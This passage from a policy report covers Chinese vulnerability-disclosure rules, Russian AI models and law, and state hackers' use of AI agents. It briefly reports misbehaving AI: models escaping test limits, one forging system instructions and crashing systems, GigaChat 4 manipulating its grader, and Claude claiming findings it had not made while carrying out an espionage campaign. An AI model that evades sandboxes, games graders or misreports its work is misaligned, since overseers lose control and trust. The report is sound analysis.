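The Ministry of State Security also collects flaws directly. It runs one of the databases that the 2021 rules encourage outside finders to use, and security companies must submit flaws to this database to be its official partners. A top-tier partner must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. The number of partners grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimum requirements and calculated that partners give the ministry at least 1,955 flaws a year. They think the ministry "almost certainly" evaluates these for offensive use, though the documents don't state this.

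The best evidence of actual use predates the 2021 rules. *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* (Moriuchi and Ladd, 2017) examined the flaws that the ministry's database published later than its American counterpart, which was usually the slower of the two. The analysis suggested that the ministry had delayed publishing some serious flaws while its hackers used them. The ministry then wiped the historical data from the database's website, according to Cary and Del Rosso.

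Evidence from after 2021 is thinner. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days and called the new rules a "likely" cause, but it had less than a year of data. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that leaked files from the Chinese contractor i-Soon include a chat about asking the police ministry for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. The chat supports the claim that officials pass flaws to hackers, but not the claim about the two-day reports.

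The Chinese government does not appear to have publicly answered the allegation about the Ministry of State Security. The closest thing to an official position is Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law, which allows government departments to use information from their cybersecurity work only to safeguard cybersecurity (CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). Using a reported flaw to spy on a foreign company would seem to break that rule, but the article provides for no outside check.

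The sharing may also help defenders. If security companies can read all the reports, they can learn to detect attacks on a flaw before the vendor fixes it. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access.

### Z.ai's ledger

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said that its work with Chinese security teams had uncovered 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. This count followed expert review and excluded duplicates, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The total exceeds the yearly minimum that 151 security companies must supply to the Ministry of State Security.

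Z.ai opened a public ledger to track the findings. Most came from outside the company. By 18 August, according to Noze's *GLM-5.3*, the security company Clouditera had submitted 1,364, or 56%, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities another 537. The totals reflect the work of many specialists, and it is unclear how much the model did alone. The ledger lists 1,097 flaws as critical or high, while My Big Plunge calls them "medium-to-high", a difference that may come from translation.

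Some of Z.ai's partners already had close ties to the state's reporting system. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the security company Qi An Xin among them. Qi An Xin runs a forum for people who look for software flaws, which feeds CNCERT's database, and the company also receives data from CNCERT. It would have had an easy way to pass on Z.ai's findings, though this does not prove that it did.

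Only 53 of the 2,436 flaws were public on 18 August. The other 98% were under embargo, which is normal while makers prepare fixes. The large number of flaws could lengthen the embargoes, because the affected projects had an average of nine each and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Makers took about nine days to fix a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019, according to figures that Cary and Del Rosso cite. A small project that receives nine reports at once will probably need longer, and until it finishes, any government with a copy of the reports knows how the project's users could be attacked.

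AI also makes it easier for an intelligence service to maintain a collection of software flaws. Flaws lose much of their value to the service once makers repair them, so it needs a steady supply. A model that finds thousands of flaws could provide one if its developer or the developer's partners report them to the state. Qihoo 360 has reported at least some. According to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026), the company said the government had confirmed 105 of the 3,432 flaws it credits to its AI system. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, thinks such reporting may matter more than whether the system technically matches Mythos.

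Z.ai later took its ledger down. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the company now says on its website that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases. Z.ai had said the ledger listed only flaws that were already public, which the 2021 rules would allow. Colville sees the removal as a sign that Chinese labs can disclose only what the government permits. That is plausible, but Colville does not cite an order to remove the ledger, and Z.ai may have acted on its own.

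The change makes Z.ai's claims harder to check from abroad. The industry ministry's database does not publish flaws, and only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can use it. The Ministry of State Security's database publishes flaws without naming the partner company that supplied each one, so outsiders would be unable to count any Z.ai findings that appear there.

It is also unclear what Z.ai told foreign maintainers. The company said it was notifying the affected projects, which Axios reported included the Linux kernel and projects from VMware and Apache. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source maintainers' public code with a GLM model. No maintainer appears to have publicly described receiving a report, so there is no independent evidence of how many of the 269 projects heard from Z.ai, or whether they heard before the Chinese government did.

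Past experience gives some reason for concern. A foreign company that filed its own flaws with the industry ministry told Cary and Del Rosso that it received no reports of flaws others had found in its products, and that reports from China had dropped sharply. This is one company's account, but CNCERT's public data show a similar decline. Its database for industrial control systems listed a few hundred new flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 and only ten in 2022.

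### Rules for the models

| Rule | Binding? | Does it address cyber misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Yes, for services offered to the public in China | Very little; mainly content |
| Standard for generative AI services, 2025 | Formally voluntary, but used in registration | Very little; mainly content and training data |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended 2025 | Yes | Yes, but without limits on a model's abilities |
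| Incident-reporting measures, 2025 | Yes | Only after a serious incident |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | No | Yes, as one of many risks |

The 2023 measures require companies to register public AI services that could influence opinion, which includes most chatbots, and to pass a security assessment. The accompanying standard tests whether a model refuses to produce prohibited content, such as calls to overthrow the state or discriminatory material, so a model that writes exploits could still pass. The measures apply to services offered to people in China, so they do not clearly cover someone who downloads a model's weights and runs it privately.

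Article 29 of the amended Cybersecurity Law forbids anyone to supply programs or tools "specifically used" for intrusions, or to give technical support to people they know are carrying them out. A general-purpose model is probably not such a tool, since most customers use it for ordinary programming. But a company could break the law if it kept helping a customer it knew was attacking someone.

The amendments also added an article on AI, which mainly commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring. It does not set a safety test that developers must pass. Article 30 requires network operators to assist the police and national security agencies with lawful investigations and national security work. It probably covers Z.ai's online service, but it does not mention handing over models or unpublished flaws.

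According to Colville, the 2025 incident measures require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. If a Chinese model broke into another company's systems during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face case, the government would probably learn of it, but the public might not.

Chinese developers disclose some problems voluntarily. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek have all reported that their agents used available network access to look for answers outside a test. DeepSeek, which gave the most detail, reported that its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub by other means after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. None of the technical papers Colville reviewed describes a model escaping a properly secured test environment or harming an outside company. There may have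 been no such incident, but the developers would not have had to publish one.

In early November 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, said it was speeding up work on new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. Ding and Anderson report that an official said the country intended to build security measures into the development process. They do not say whether the standards would be mandatory or would cover hacking ability. The standards' legal status will matter because Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network products and services to meet mandatory national standards, while companies can choose whether to follow voluntary ones.

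### How American practice differs

In the United States, reporting software flaws is largely voluntary. Researchers can tell the software's maker, sell the information through a reward programme or publish it. Nearly 300 approved organisations can give a flaw a public identification number, which automatically adds it to a national database. The government cannot force a company or researcher to submit a flaw to this system, according to Cary and Del Rosso.

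American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations, after an internal government review. But they have to find or buy the flaws, or persuade someone to hand them over, whereas the Chinese government receives many of them automatically under Chinese law. Cary and Del Rosso advise against copying the Chinese system, because the US government has neither the authority nor the means to use the information to defend private networks.

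China and the United States are more alike on AI incidents. Colville notes that no comprehensive federal law requires American developers to tell the public when a model causes an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several incidents, but the public first learned of the Hugging Face case from the victim. A Chinese victim might find it harder to speak out, because Article 28 of the Cybersecurity Law requires anyone who publishes information about an intrusion to follow national regulations.

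## What has Russia built, and under what rules?

Russia has two main developers of large general-purpose models, the state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex. Both publish open-weight models and say that Russia trails China and the United States. Little is publicly known about how well their models can hack, because the developers report scores for programming but not for cyberattacks, and no independent cyber test of a Russian model appears to be public. Russia's new AI law sets conditions on where a model comes from, where its data is stored and what it may output, but few of these conditions relate to cyber misuse.

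### Sber's GigaChat

In June 2026, Sber's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, said that GigaChat Ultra had more than 700 billion parameters, according to the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg. Sber's model card, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, gives the total as 702 billion, of which the model uses 36 billion at a time. This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each word through only a few parts of the model, so a very large model needs much less computing power to run.

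Sber trained the base model on books, academic writing, code and mathematics in ten languages. AI models generated about 5.5 trillion tokens of this material, including millions of mathematics and programming problems with solutions. Sber then trained the model on examples of good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers.

July's GigaChat 3.5 Ultra is smaller, with 432 billion parameters, but mostly better. Sber also added reinforcement learning, the kind of training that accounts for much of the recent Chinese progress. The model card, Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, includes these scores:

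| Test | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 49.3 | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 73.6 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| Average of all 15 tests | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

GigaChat 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 have similar average scores, partly because GigaChat did better on tests of Russian. It did worse than DeepSeek on every programming test. DeepSeek had already replaced V3.2 with V4 by the time GigaChat 3.5 came out.

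The command-line score matters most for hacking, because an agent attacking a network works largely through a command line. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scored 13.5% on Terminal-Bench, while GLM-5.3 scored 88.2% on a slightly newer version. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra is at some disadvantage in this comparison because it is an "instant" model, which answers without first working through a problem at length, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of 75 points.

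Sber says it has since caught up. Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026) reports that the company presented GigaChat 4 on 26 November and lets developers use it under the permissive MIT licence. The model can plan a task, use tools, check its results and work alone for several hours. Sber's press release, published by Business Standard as *Sber Unveils Next Generation of GigaChat 4* (2026), ranks GigaChat 4 ahead of GLM-5.3 in programming and level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in agent work.

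These are Sber's own averages, and the release does not name the tests behind them, so it is unclear whether GigaChat 4 has closed the gap in command-line work or scored well on easier tasks. Two months earlier, Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, had said that Russian models were about half a year behind Chinese ones and that the gap might last, according to Life.ru's *Греф* (2026). Gref had little reason to understate his own company's work. Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, agreed with him later that month that AI was hard to develop in Russia, as BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026) reports.

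GigaChat 3.1 Ultra had earlier ranked 22nd on MERA, a Russian benchmark that tests models in Russian, with a score of 0.712 out of 1, according to MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026). A May commentary from the Russian state outlet Ukraina.ru, *Как России построить "суверенный интеллект". И будет ли он суверенным?* (2026), praised GigaChat's knowledge of Russian law and culture but found it noticeably weaker at writing code and working as an agent.

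### Yandex and the dispute over Qwen

In July 2026, Gref told the upper house of parliament that Sber was the only Russian company still developing its own models. He said Yandex was only further training Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. Yandex called this untrue and said it kept the full development cycle in-house, according to RIA Novosti's *ИИ "Яндекса" не зависит от внешних решений, заявили в компании* (2026).

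Gref was right about at least one important model, YandexGPT 5 Pro. Yandex started from the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B and then trained the model at length on Russian and other material, according to iPhones.ru's *Герман Греф заявил, что Яндекс дообучает (китайский) Qwen, и это не радует*, which cites the newspaper Kommersant. Starting from Qwen made some experiments up to 20 times faster. LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex* says that Yandex also started its October 2025 model, Alice AI LLM, from open weights, but this source is less reliable because it compiles information from elsewhere. A model built on Qwen contains a good deal of Yandex's work but still depends on a foreign company's weights.

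Two months after Gref's speech, Yandex published Alice AI Foundation LLM, which it says it trained from scratch with no foreign components. The model has 80 billion parameters, of which it uses three billion at a time, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» создал с нуля новую большую языковую модель* (2026). Mikhail Koroteev of Russia's Financial University told the newspaper that the release was a response to the dispute and an attempt to catch up with Sber.

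CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в опенсорс свою новую ИИ-модель, обученную с нуля* (2026) reports that in Yandex's tests the new model matched a smaller Qwen model on olympiad mathematics and beat a larger Nvidia model on programming. The new model also beat DeepSeek's much larger V4 Flash on factual questions. Yandex wrote two of the factual tests from Russian search queries and questions to its assistant, which could favour a model trained on Yandex's data. Yandex published the questions and answers, so others can repeat the comparison.

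The new model is still small. A common rule of thumb gives the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use × training tokens

For Yandex's model, that is 6 × 3 billion × 18 trillion, or about 3 × 10^23 calculations. The same formula gives about 1.2 × 10^24 for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra from its synthetic text alone, if the model read each token once. Sber therefore probably used at least four times as much computing as Yandex. A Sber representative told Vedomosti that there were already many compact models and that the flagships would decide a country's position.

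Yandex has not disclosed the cost. Experts who spoke to Vedomosti estimated it at 150 million to about 4 billion rubles, or roughly $2 million to $47 million. The estimates vary because some experts counted only the main training run and others assumed rented Nvidia systems. Yandex separately expected to spend 3.5 billion rubles in 2026 on people who write and grade training examples.

The version Yandex published in September is a base model, which continues text but is not yet a finished assistant. Yandex calls it an experiment on the way to a reasoning model that will run its Alice assistant's agents. That future model will be a better guide to Yandex's ability than this one.

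### How Russian is a model trained from scratch?

Natalya Kasperskaya, a co-founder of Kaspersky who now heads the data-security group InfoWatch, told a conference in May 2026 that Russia had nothing of its own to introduce, according to Kommersant's *Касперская предупредила о рисках использования зарубежного генеративного ИИ*. She argued that companies using foreign services hand over knowledge of their infrastructure that an adversary could use against them, and that running a foreign model on their own machines to prevent leaks limits what it can do.

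Kasperskaya's claim goes too far if taken literally. Sber had described its GigaChat models as "created from scratch" in *GigaChat Family* (2025), and its 702-billion-parameter model was already public when she spoke. For GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, Sber also published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points during training. Outsiders can use them to examine how the model developed, and a convincing set would be much harder to produce for a company that had only retrained someone else's model. Checkpoints are better evidence than a press release, though they do not show where the training data came from.

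Her criticism about dependence is stronger. Anton Frolov, who runs Sber's generative AI development, said that Sber used both Russian and foreign data, and that avoiding English data would be like shooting yourself in the foot. CNews' *В России вслед за суверенным Рунетом создадут суверенный ИИ* reports his example of how foreign data can affect an AI model, which may draw Disney's Winnie-the-Pooh instead of the Soviet one. Sber gives Russian texts extra weight in training to counter this.

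The origin of the 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens is harder to establish, because the GigaChat 3.1 model card does not name the models that generated them. Sber may have used its own models, in which case the data is as Russian as the rest of the system. If it used foreign models, GigaChat was partly distilled from them, even though Sber never copied another developer's weights.

Sber also uses methods published by other developers. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra uses multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek introduced, and its model card refers users to DeepSeek's and Moonshot's guides for running models of similar size. Reusing published research is common and doesn't contradict Sber's claim to have trained the weights itself, but training from scratch is a more limited form of independence than the word "sovereign" suggests.

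Frolov argued that training from scratch gives Sber control of the most expensive stage. Retraining an open model often damages its existing knowledge, he said, and its developer could stop releasing new versions. The second risk has grown since he spoke in March, because Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model and China's draft export rules could affect others.

Russian programmers have been less concerned about foreign models. CNews' *Вайбкодинг угрожает цифровому суверенитету России?* (2026) reports that they now write and maintain most of the code in Russian information systems with AI services built on foreign models, though CNews admits that the exact share is a guess. Ivan Oseledets, head of the Russian research institute AIRI, named Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code among the most popular tools. All three send requests to outside servers, the leak Kasperskaya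 was worried about.

### Chips and sanctions

Russia does not mass-produce chips that could replace Nvidia's for training large models. Ukraina.ru reports that Russian AI processors are still in small-batch testing and that data centres in Siberia, where power is cheap and the air is cold, depend on foreign chips imported through complicated routes. Imports of graphics processors and other AI chips in 2024 were 84% below the level before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The figure leaves out some shipments through third countries, so the real fall was probably smaller.

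Sber evidently has access to some advanced hardware. Its MERA entry for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra lists 32 Nvidia H100 chips used to run the test. American rules bar the sale of these chips to Russia. The entry does not cover the hardware used to train the model, or show who owned the chips or where they were. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a Russian server design that is promoted as "sovereign architecture" but relies entirely on grey-market AI chips.

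The Russian government has deliberately continued to allow imports of Nvidia's chips without the company's permission. From 27 May 2026, an industry ministry order ended such imports of many Western computer brands for state and large corporate customers, but Nvidia's chips were not on the list. Ukraina.ru calls the dependence on these chips dangerous but accepts it as necessary for having large Russian models. It also reports that equipment prices have risen by 30–60% and that orders from Russian manufacturers can take up to six months.

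Gref discussed buying Chinese chips for GigaChat during Vladimir Putin's visit to China in May. Dnes.bg reports that Vedyakhin would not give details in June, calling the talks commercial negotiations. It is therefore unclear whether Sber has bought any chips, how many it wants, or whether it would use them to train models or only to run them.

Running a finished model on a different make of chip is usually easier than training a new model on it. Vedyakhin named CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as an obstacle for any competitor. Developers have written most tools for training large models around CUDA, so Sber would have to adapt and retest its own tools if it switched chips. Sber also trained GigaChat 3.5 entirely in FP8, a compact number format, so it would need either a new chip that handles FP8 reliably or a different training method.

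Sber has been getting more out of each chip. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra needs about a quarter as much working memory per token as its predecessor, and the new 37-billion-parameter version of GigaChat 4 can run on one or two graphics cards. Vedyakhin gave customers' demand for clear prices as the reason, and customers everywhere want cheaper models, though a shortage of chips would also be a good reason to do this.

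Russian AI development faces obstacles besides sanctions, and more chips would not remove them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares Russian technology companies with Nebius, which Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, set up in the Netherlands. Nebius has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing. Carnegie argues that a company in Russia could not win such a contract, partly because no global corporation wants to give Russian state agencies access to its clients' data. The Atlantic Council also cites emigration by scientists and cuts to civilian research.

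### What is known about cyber ability

The closest thing to a security result for GigaChat comes from MERA's two sets of exam-style questions, where GigaChat 3.1 Ultra correctly answered 84% and 89% of the computer security questions. These scores provide almost no evidence about its ability to hack, because a model can explain what a buffer overflow is without being able to find one in a real program.

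Gref's figure of a half-year lag behind China allows a rough estimate of Russian models' cyber skills. Chinese models are about four months behind American ones on short cyber tasks and seven or eight months behind on long attacks. If Gref's figure applied to cyber skills, Russian models would trail American ones by about ten months on short tasks and more than a year on long attacks. In September 2026, that would have put them near the American models of late 2025, which rarely wrote working exploits.

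However, a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it writes exploits, because that skill seems to depend a lot on training with security tasks, as the gap between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 suggests. Sber now also uses reinforcement learning and could add security tasks to it, but neither the GigaChat 3.5 model card nor the GigaChat 4 press release mentions such training.

Sber reports in its press release that GigaChat 4 turned the data from an old Mario cartridge into a Mac application without seeing the game's source code. Understanding a finished program without its source is also a hacking skill, and UK AISI tests it. But Sber chose this demonstration and did not say how many attempts failed.

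In the other case, GigaChat 4 manipulated the system that graded its answers during training into solving the mathematics problems for it. This shows that the model could exploit a weakness in its training set-up. It is not evidence that the model can break into a computer, because a cleverly worded answer may be enough to manipulate a grader that is itself a language model.

In their published comparisons, the British and American institutes have focused on American and Chinese models. Testers with limited time choose leading or widely used models, and GigaChat is not widely used abroad. The download page for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra showed 1,308 downloads in a month, while GLM-5.3 had 94,403 about a week after its weights were released. Sber offers other versions of the file, so its total is higher, but hardly by enough to close the gap.

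The absence of tests does not show whether Russian models are weak or strong. A secret military model would not appear in public rankings, whether it was good or bad. According to Dnes.bg, Putin said in the spring that Russia was one of three countries able to develop their own models for sensitive uses such as government and defence. His claim was about independence and included no measure of performance.

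Anyone with enough chips could remove much of the uncertainty about the public models by testing them. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra's weights and ExploitBench are both available, and a few runs would show how close the model gets to a complete exploit. GigaChat 4 would now be the better model to test, especially since Sber says it equals DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in agent work. DeepSeek's model is much better at web attacks than at exploits, so even if Sber is right, the comparison doesn't show which of these skills GigaChat 4 has.

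Russia's security companies could matter more than its model developers. Positive Technologies, Kaspersky, Solar and the Sber-founded BI.ZONE have specialists who know how to find flaws and customers who would pay for the results. They could build a harness around an open-weight Chinese model, much as Qihoo 360 did with Tulongfeng. Testing GigaChat alone would not show what such a system could do, or what Russian state hackers could do with the foreign models they are free to use.

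### How the AI law was softened

Putin signed Russia's first federal AI law on 26 July 2026. It took effect on 1 September, but the rules for registering models do not start until 1 March 2027. The law covers "large foundation models", which it defines as programs with at least one billion parameters that can perform intellectual tasks at or above human level, according to RTVI's *Суверенный и национальный*.

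The law creates two categories of AI model, sovereign and national. A Russian developer must carry out every stage of building a sovereign model itself and be able to reproduce the whole process. A national model may contain foreign components, including open-source ones. Both must process requests and store data in Russia, and comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". Goncharuk (2026) also reports this last requirement in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ*, an article for the government's newspaper.

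The digital ministry's first draft, in March, was much stricter. It proposed a separate category of "trusted" models, which would have to pass cybersecurity checks by the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC). FSTEC could then allow the models into government systems and critical infrastructure. By May, Kommersant was reporting that sovereign and national models would also need FSTEC and FSB certification, and that certified models might be preinstalled on every smartphone and tablet in return.

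Rosneft, the state oil company, questioned whether anyone could build models under the draft rules, according to UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia's "Sovereign AI" Plan* (2026). Rosneft and other companies, including the power-grid company Rosseti and the mobile operator MegaFon, warned that the rules would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20–40% and double the time to bring products to market. They said that all Russian developers used foreign components and open data, and that there was too little public text in Russian.

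The government rewrote the bill in June, cutting it from 21 articles to 13. Antipov (2026), in *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»*, describes the main changes:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Regulating AI in general | Supporting large models |
| Training data | Russian data only | No such limit |
| Developers | Russian citizens only | Russian companies |
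| Security checks | "Trusted" status after FSB and FSTEC checks | "Trusted" status dropped |
| AI-generated content | Mandatory labels | No such rule |

The signed law restored the labelling rule in a weaker form, requiring sites and apps with more than 500,000 daily users to give people a way to label AI-generated content.

It is less clear whether the signed law kept security certification. Accounts of the law by Goncharuk, RTVI and the Atlantic Council describe the values check and the data rules but no certification by FSTEC or the FSB. The government could still require it in the decree on how models get their status, which officials were drafting in September. The FSB does keep one role, in agreeing the rules for access to government data. PLN-Pskov's *Путин подписал закон о регулировании ИИ в России* reports that developers may train on data from government information systems under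 access rules that the government must agree with the security authorities, which Antipov identifies as the FSB.

The decree will also have to define "fully Russian". An official in the office of Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister then in charge of the subject, said that a sovereign model's code, architecture and infrastructure must all be domestic. If infrastructure included chips, a model trained on Nvidia hardware would not qualify. But the minister for digital development, Maksut Shadayev, expects at least two sovereign models and several national ones to be registered in spring 2027, so the government presumably intends a looser reading.

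Kirill Dozmarov of Moscow State University told Vedomosti that until March "sovereign" is only a marketing term. The developer will have to show that it can repeat every step, from preparing the data to running the finished model, so training from scratch will not be enough by itself.

Registration could become valuable because the law lets the government decide where only sovereign or national models are allowed. In November, the ministry proposed making these models mandatory in education, health care, public administration and critical infrastructure, with some exceptions. *Российский ИИ по обязанности. Минцифры назвало четыре сферы, где хочет ужесточить правила* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the proposal would let organisations use an open foreign model alongside a sovereign one to compare the results. Some participants in government discussions wanted to allow only sovereign models, while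 others wanted to keep the right to run and retrain free foreign ones. The government has not yet decided.

Shadayev acknowledged that free open models sometimes outperform Russian ones. This could create a security problem for critical infrastructure. A power company that had to use a weaker model to search its software for flaws would find fewer of them, while its attackers could use any model. The ministry's proposal to allow a foreign model alongside the Russian one would reduce this problem.

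### Censorship, data security and cyber misuse

Russian officials use the word "security" for several aims, including control over what models tell people. Deputy minister Alexander Shoitov, whose ministry drafted the law, said in April that AI should have censorship mechanisms that block certain questions and answers. The law contains no list of forbidden prompts, according to the Atlantic Council, but developers who want official status must show that their models follow Russia's speech restrictions. The council expects some developers to block more than the law requires. It cites a 2025 study that found GigaChat and YandexGPT often refused to answer sensitive questions.

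Another aim is to keep Russian data away from foreign companies. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Igor Ashmanov, a Russian technology entrepreneur, warned a presidential council in December 2025 that officials who used Western models for daily work would inevitably leak state secrets. Storing data in Russia addresses that risk but does not make the software secure. Alexei Lukatsky of Positive Technologies told Vedomosti that training a model from scratch does not guarantee security either. He recommended auditing the architecture, code, data and intermediate weights, which a developer could allow without publishing everything.

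Neither aim has much to do with stopping someone from using a Russian model to attack others. A filter that blocks questions about the war in Ukraine could also block requests for malware, but only if a developer built and tested it for that purpose. FSB and FSTEC checks would not necessarily have covered misuse, since an agency can check that a model is safe to install in a ministry without asking what it would help a criminal do.

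Sber has published little about misuse. Its default instructions for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra tell the model to answer safely and in line with Russian law. The model scored 93% for harmlessness in MERA's general test of values, which does not test hacking requests. The GigaChat 3.5 model card and the GigaChat 4 press release give no results for refusing hacking requests. The press release also lists manipulating the grader among GigaChat 4's capabilities.

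GigaChat's weights are public, so any refusals would protect it from misuse no better than they protect GLM-5.3. Its misuse may be limited today mainly because attackers have better open models.

### Selling sovereign models abroad

The law also makes exports a goal. According to the Atlantic Council, Article 2 lists promotion abroad among its aims, Article 7 allows developers with state support to export, and Article 12 makes promotion part of Russia's international AI policy.

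In June, Vedyakhin told Reuters that Sber was already offering to build models for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that wanted their own AI but could not afford to develop it. He admitted that such a model would at first be slower and in some areas less intelligent than those from Anthropic or DeepSeek. But he said it would cost less, could be adapted by Sber to local material, and would match the buyer's "traditional values". He also said demand was strong and that some had offered to pay, though Dnes.bg's account of the interview names no buyer.

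The Atlantic Council asks what such a buyer would control. A government that runs its own copy of the weights can keep its data at home and go on using the model if relations with Russia deteriorate, but one that rents a service from Russia can do neither. Russian law also gives the state wide powers to obtain data from the provider. Sber's open licences allow governments to run their own copies. But Vedyakhin said that partners lack the specialists to train and configure the model, so many would still depend on Sber for updates, filters and support.

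Russia's own rules complicate the offer, because a model must process requests and store data in Russia to count as sovereign or national. A foreign government would presumably want everything on its own territory, and it is unclear how Russian law would classify a copy running there.

The exported systems would also depend on other countries' technology. A buyer would need Nvidia or Chinese chips to run them, and the software around the model may be foreign too. For example, the first AI assistant for civil servants in Russia's official software register runs on Ollama and ChromaDB, two open-source tools from American developers.

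For foreign governments, the more immediate risk is surveillance. The Atlantic Council warns that an authoritarian buyer could use a model to suppress opposition material, label protests as security threats or flag people who ask sensitive questions. A model could do this without being able to write exploits, even if it were well behind the leading Chinese and American models.

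## Do Chinese and Russian state hackers use these models?

Hackers linked to the Chinese state use both Chinese and American models. In October 2026, one group used a DeepSeek model to attack more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The clearest Russian case was much smaller and also involved a Chinese model. In the cases described in most detail, people chose the targets and the AI did work that skilled hackers could already do, but did it much faster.

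Russian military hackers have used a Chinese model, Chinese state hackers have used an American one, and North Korean groups have used an attack tool written in China. None of these cases shows that a model's developer took part in an attack. The claim that a country "has AI that can hack" can mean that its companies have built a capable model, that its intelligence services use one, or that someone somewhere does, and these don't always go together.

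### The Claude campaign of 2025

The first large case involved an American model, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic attributed the September 2025 campaign against roughly 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The law firm Paul, Weiss says in its summary, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic said that a small number of the break-ins succeeded and that Claude sometimes claimed to have found things it had not, so the hackers had to check its work.

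The 80 to 90% figure describes Claude's share of the work, which is different from its contribution to the result. For example, choosing a target takes little time but decides what the operation is for. In a later analysis, *Frontier Red Team*, Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers had used about as many techniques as a medium-risk group. The campaign was unusual because an AI agent had coordinated those techniques.

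Anthropic could see the requests sent to Claude, so its account of what Claude did is strong evidence. Its attribution of the activity to the Chinese state is harder to assess because Anthropic did not publish the technical traces other investigators would need to check it.

### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

Most of the 2026 cases involve ARTEX, a harness that a Chinese engineer published in July as a free tool for authorised security testing. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan the attack and run ordinary hacking tools. ARTEX has no model of its own but works with models from almost any developer. The engineer withdrew the code in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership of the tool in November and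 began selling a professional version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

The hackers who used DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries belong to a group that the American security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the group running ARTEX on DeepSeek and a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. CrowdStrike labels the group "China-nexus", and one of its executives called it a nation-state actor, but neither description names a ministry or military unit.

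The campaign began on 17 October. Its targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies, and American defence and semiconductor companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The agents decided which commands to run and tried another approach when one failed. A person set the goals and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator also supplied data from earlier leaks, which the agent used to read mailboxes and reach the internal network.

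CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives a total of about 140 compromised targets, based on what the company told CyberScoop. This estimate includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the break-in had succeeded.

The main gain was speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could enter more than 1,500. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's conclusion that a single operator can probably attack more targets at once with ARTEX than by hand.

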